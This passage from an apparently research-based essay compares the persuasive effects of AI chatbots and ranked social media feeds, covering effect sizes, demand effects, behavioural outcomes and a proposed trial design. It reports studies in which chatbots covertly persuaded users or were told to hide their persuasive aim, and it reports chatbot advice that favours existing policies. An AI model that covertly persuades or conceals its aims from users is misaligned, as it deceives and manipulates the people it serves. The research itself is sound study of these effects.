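times as high for existing policies. The researchers report a larger ratio of 7.5, probably because their statistical model compares matched versions of each dilemma instead of overall averages. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so switching to another model would rarely help. The bias was not universal, since the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

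If this preference for existing policy holds outside these scenarios, a chatbot would tend to oppose a reform until it became law and then defend it, whichever party had proposed it. Some caution about change is sensible, because repealing a policy causes disruption that never adopting it would have avoided. But giving millions of people advice like this would make both good and bad policies harder to remove. The study measured only the advice, not whether anyone's support for existing policies grew.

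Another drawback of agreement is that shared mistakes don't cancel out. If 101 people vote on a factual question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is right much more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, nobody disagrees. The real loss of accuracy would be smaller, because people read the same newspapers and follow the same accounts, so their mistakes are already far from independent. It would also shrink if people checked the chatbot's answers elsewhere.

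Optimists acknowledge some of this. According to a summary of Williams's essay on the news site Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, in which experts would assemble facts for citizens and officials. Lippmann's plan was openly elitist and depended on the experts being right.

Matthews makes a similar point about the age of network television. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on the air because the consensus had moved.

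## How do the effects compare once they are measured the same way?

Measured in the same unit, the best-known chatbot debunking effect is about nine times as large as the main effect of X's feed algorithm. But much of that gap comes from which beliefs the researchers measured and in which people. On a broader set of beliefs, the chatbot's effect was less than twice as large as the feed algorithm's.

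The headline figures can't be compared directly, because the 20% fall in belief is a share of people's starting rating, while the shift of 0.12 SD is a share of the spread in people's answers. Participants in the first debunking experiment started at about 84 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings fell by 16.8 points, or 20%. If the same scale had been labeled from −50 to 50, they would have started at about 34, and the same fall would have been 49%.

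### Converting the results

A standardized effect avoids this problem:

standardized effect = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / SD

For the chatbot, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* gives a difference of 16.8 points and a standardized effect of 1.15, which implies an SD of

16.8 / 1.15 ≈ 14.6 points

For the feed, we can start with a yes-or-no outcome. If a share *p* of people answer yes, the SD is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Among people who stayed on X's chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues found that 19.6% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, so the SD is

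√(0.196 × 0.804) ≈ 0.397

Switching the algorithm on raised that share by 5.5 percentage points, which gives

0.055 / 0.397 ≈ 0.14 SD

This is close to the 0.12 SD for the overall index of attitudes.

Even in the same unit, the effects describe different groups of people, because the debunking experiment included only believers. In the first experiment, 72.2% of those who completed the opening questions qualified. If the rest would not have changed their beliefs at all, and including them would have raised the SD to 30 points, the average effect would be 0.722 × 16.8 ≈ 12.1 points, or about 0.40 SD.

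A fairer comparison needs no such assumptions. Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, whether or not they believed them. Leaving out any that matched the theory under discussion, average belief fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. The SD of the average rating was 20.0 points, so the effect was

(3.05 + 1.64) / 20.0 ≈ 0.23 SD

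The paper's own calculation gives 0.21.

| Outcome | Difference | SD | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: the theory discussed, first experiment | 16.8 points | 14.6 | 1.15 |
| Chatbot: the theory discussed, second experiment | 12.3 points | 15.6 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot: other conspiracy theories | 4.7 points | 20.0 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Feed: considering the Trump investigations unacceptable | 5.5 percentage points | 39.7 | 0.14 |
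| Feed: lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | 7.4 percentage points | 47.2 | 0.16 |
| Feed: overall index of attitudes | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.12 |

The chatbot's largest effects are on a single belief that it was given in advance and argued against directly. Feeds don't target a reader's belief in this way. A fair comparison for the 1.15 would be a feed's effect on whichever belief its posts happened to attack most, which nobody has measured.

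### Minutes, instructions and follow-up

The debunking conversation lasted 8.4 minutes on average, while the participants on X used their assigned feed for seven weeks, which would be about 1,000 minutes at 20 minutes a day. Dividing each effect by the time it took would be misleading, because the effect of a conversation can't keep growing at the same rate. If it did, ten times as much debunking would lower belief by 168 points on a 100-point scale.

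The minutes also differ in how attentive people are. The debunking study admitted only people who could write a coherent answer and pass attention checks, while people who use feeds aren't screened for attention. When the researchers tried a panel known for less attentive respondents, only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the screening. Belief still fell by 11.0 points among the 101 who went on to qualify, though this small study had no control group.

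Instructions may matter even more. The debunking chatbot was instructed to persuade, while X's algorithm was the product as the company ran it. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which a chatbot covertly tried to persuade people, is closer to the X experiment in length and in how casually people used the product. That chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, less than a third of the feed's 0.12 SD, which reverses the ranking. This doesn't prove that feeds are stronger, because Kalla's chatbot argued about one economic policy that may seldom have come up, while the X index covered many issues in the news.

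The comparison can also depend on when participants were last surveyed. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feed, so the experiment can't show how long the shift in opinion would have lasted once they left it. The effect of debunking lasted two months in the original study, but persuasion on policy issues seems to fade much more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

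### Rating the same belief twice

Most chatbot experiments ask people to rate a belief before and after the conversation. Comparing people with their own starting point makes small changes easier to detect. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change.

In the debunking experiments, people also wrote out their evidence just before their first rating, and *Just the Facts* points out that explaining a belief can prompt reflection or expose gaps in understanding. In the original study, however, 303 participants described a theory that closely matched one of the 15 they had already rated, before they were asked to explain anything. By those earlier ratings, belief fell by 12.0 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, so the order of the questions can't explain most of the effect.

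Many researchers justify asking participants the same question twice by citing Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), who compared designs and found little distortion. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* warns that this conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. They may respond to repeated questions differently from newcomers.

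### Are people saying what researchers want to hear?

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match. Debunking experiments look vulnerable to this. Participants name a conspiracy theory, hear an AI argue against it for eight minutes and then see the same question again, so they can easily guess the purpose.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much such guesses matter. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news articles from outlets with different political reputations. In another, they decided whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The researchers told a random group what they expected to find, then calculated

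demand effect = (treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people not told)

Telling participants the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better. In one version, some participants heard that the researchers expected one result and others heard the opposite, but neither group changed its answers to match. The researchers also offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes changed the results, but it had no detectable effect on average across all the experiments.

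Part of the explanation is inattention. Only about a third of people who received no extra information could pick the study's hypothesis from a list, and in the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. These results are less reassuring for chatbot studies, where the purpose is harder to miss and the chatbot has argued with people for several minutes.

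Later work also found small effects. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed people's answers up or down in 11 classic economics tasks and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 SD. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such pressure to manufacture a result. They pushed people in opposite directions on the two decisions being compared and found no evidence that this could eliminate or reverse the difference between them. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

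A demand effect of 0.13 SD would account for only about a ninth of the 1.15 SD debunking effect, but it would be slightly larger than the whole feed effect. There are two reasons to doubt that demand produced the result on X. People who switched the algorithm off also knew that the researchers had changed their feed, yet their opinions didn't move. And those who switched it on followed more conservative accounts, which takes more effort than answering a survey question.

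If participants in chatbot experiments mainly wanted to please the researchers, telling them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them should make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, this disclosure reduced persuasion, which suggests that resistance to being persuaded outweighed any wish to please the researchers. Some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim, and others saw a version that also quoted its instructions, including the order to hide that aim. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen.

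*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites persistence as further evidence that the changes were real, since people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't establish whether the other 11 points were real changes that faded or answers that were never sincere.

### From intentions to actions

In the debunking study's second experiment, stated intentions changed less than belief, which fell by 0.79 SD. People's intention to ignore or unfollow accounts that promoted the theory rose by 0.39 SD, and their willingness to ignore or argue with believers rose by 0.42 SD. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell by 0.12 SD, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because few people had wanted to join one before.

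The researchers also tried to measure an action, by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asking whether they wanted to sign. They dropped this measure because other people judged only about half of the petitions to be clearly opposed to the theory. For example, one person who believed that the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more openness about aliens.

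Moral views show a similar gap between judgments and intentions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot changed people's judgments of how immoral the behavior in short stories was, and that the change lasted 14 days. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the behavior were less consistent.

Chatbots can nevertheless change people's behaviour when instructed to. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. A chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or child poverty, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person opened a separate website, entered their name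 and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Giving part of their bonus to the organization behind it | +4.9 points of the bonus | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to that organization | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD. We can compare this with signing even without knowing how many people in the control group signed. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 0.5, so the effect on signing was at least

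0.197 / 0.5 ≈ 0.39 SD

Behavior changed more than twice as much as the stated attitude, perhaps partly because signing took only a minute and the chatbot had specifically asked people to sign.

A chatbot's effect on attitudes was also a poor guide to its effect on behavior. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18 and not significant. With so few strategies, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of models and instructions, found a correlation of only 0.05.

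The attitude change came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore get people to act on a belief without making the belief more extreme, and a study that measures only attitudes will not detect this effect.

The results for donations were similar. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

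All these actions were easy, and people took them within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and Hewitt's team leaves open whether chatbots have similar effects on more demanding behavior, such as vaccination, or on which news people read. Neither set of experiments measured voting.

Feeds have changed behavior too. Turning on X's feed algorithm raised the share of people who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. This increase is about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly as large as the change in attitudes.

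### Recollection or records?

Many surveys ask people how much they use chatbots or social media instead of recording it. Even random errors in the answers make a real relationship look weaker. Suppose chatbot use and certainty have a true correlation of 0.20, and people's reports of their use have a correlation of 0.5 with their actual use. The survey would then find a correlation of about

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

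Non-random errors could instead exaggerate the relationship. People who believe chatbots have made them more certain may overestimate how much they used chatbots, just as people can misremember how their beliefs have changed.

In the full sample of the X experiment, 85.4% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A browser extension checked the actual setting for a smaller group of volunteers and found that 89.2% were on their assigned feed. So people do not seem to have greatly exaggerated how well they followed the instructions. But the volunteers may have been unusually conscientious, and the extension recorded the setting only when they ran it, not throughout the seven weeks. The main results held among people whose setting the researchers had confirmed.

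That is an easy case because people only had to remember which of two tabs they had used. Estimating hours of scrolling, or how often chatbot conversations turned to politics, is much harder.

### A trial of chatbots against feeds

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a feed and then compared their beliefs. Such a trial would need three groups for about 12 weeks:

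- a chatbot group, who use an ordinary commercial chatbot, with memory switched on and no special instructions, to follow the news and look things up
- a feed group, who use the standard ranked feed of a large platform for the same purposes
- a comparison group, who avoid both for news and get an unrelated app, such as a puzzle game

The puzzle game serves as a placebo. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a five-month field experiment that encouraged young adults to follow progressive video creators. Another group followed creators who made almost no political content, which helped the researchers separate the effect of political videos from that of spending more time on social media.

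Ideally, participants would be light users of both chatbots and social media feeds. The X experiment suggests that starting to use a ranked feed can change opinions even when stopping does not, so a trial of people who have used feeds for ten years might find no effect. Light users are unusual, however, so the trial should also include some heavy users and analyze them separately. Researchers should measure participants' trust in AI at the start, as Kim and colleagues did, because debunking worked better on people who trusted AI.

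Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers would choose ten topics, half of them factual and half about values. Each participant would add one belief that matters to them. This would show whether effects on such beliefs differ from effects on opinions in general.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Extremity | Distance of each rating from the midpoint, before, after and three months later |
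| Certainty | A separate rating from 0 to 100 at the same times |
| Resistance | Movement after reading a counterargument on half the topics, chosen at random |
| Accuracy | Share of factual questions answered correctly |
| Behavior | Logged use, accounts followed, articles opened, and a real donation to one of two opposing causes |

Participants should be able to donate to causes on either side, so that the donations can show hardening in either direction. To check for demand effects, the researchers could tell a few participants that they expect chatbots to harden beliefs, and a few others that they expect feeds to. They would also need to save the posts and replies people saw, because companies can change either product during the trial.

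A study comparing the products should let people decide how long to spend on each. If someone scrolls for an hour a day but asks a chatbot only two questions, that difference is part of how the products affect them. Forcing equal time would instead measure the effect of each minute.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

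*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three practical matters change this number:

1. Ratings taken beforehand make the estimate more precise. If they have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ratings, the trial needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 800 per group.
2. Some people will use the wrong product. If 85.4% comply, as on X, and the rest do what the other group is doing, the measured difference shrinks to 0.854 − 0.146 ≈ 71% of its true size. The trial then needs 1 / 0.71² ≈ 2 times as many people, or about 1,600 per group.
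3. Some people will drop out. On X, 4,965 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey completed the last one, or 82%. At that rate, each group must start with about 1,950 people.

Three groups would therefore need almost 6,000 people, about as many as completed the first survey in the X experiment. If the researchers treated extremity, certainty and resistance as equally important and tightened the significance level to allow for three tests, the total would rise to about 7,800.
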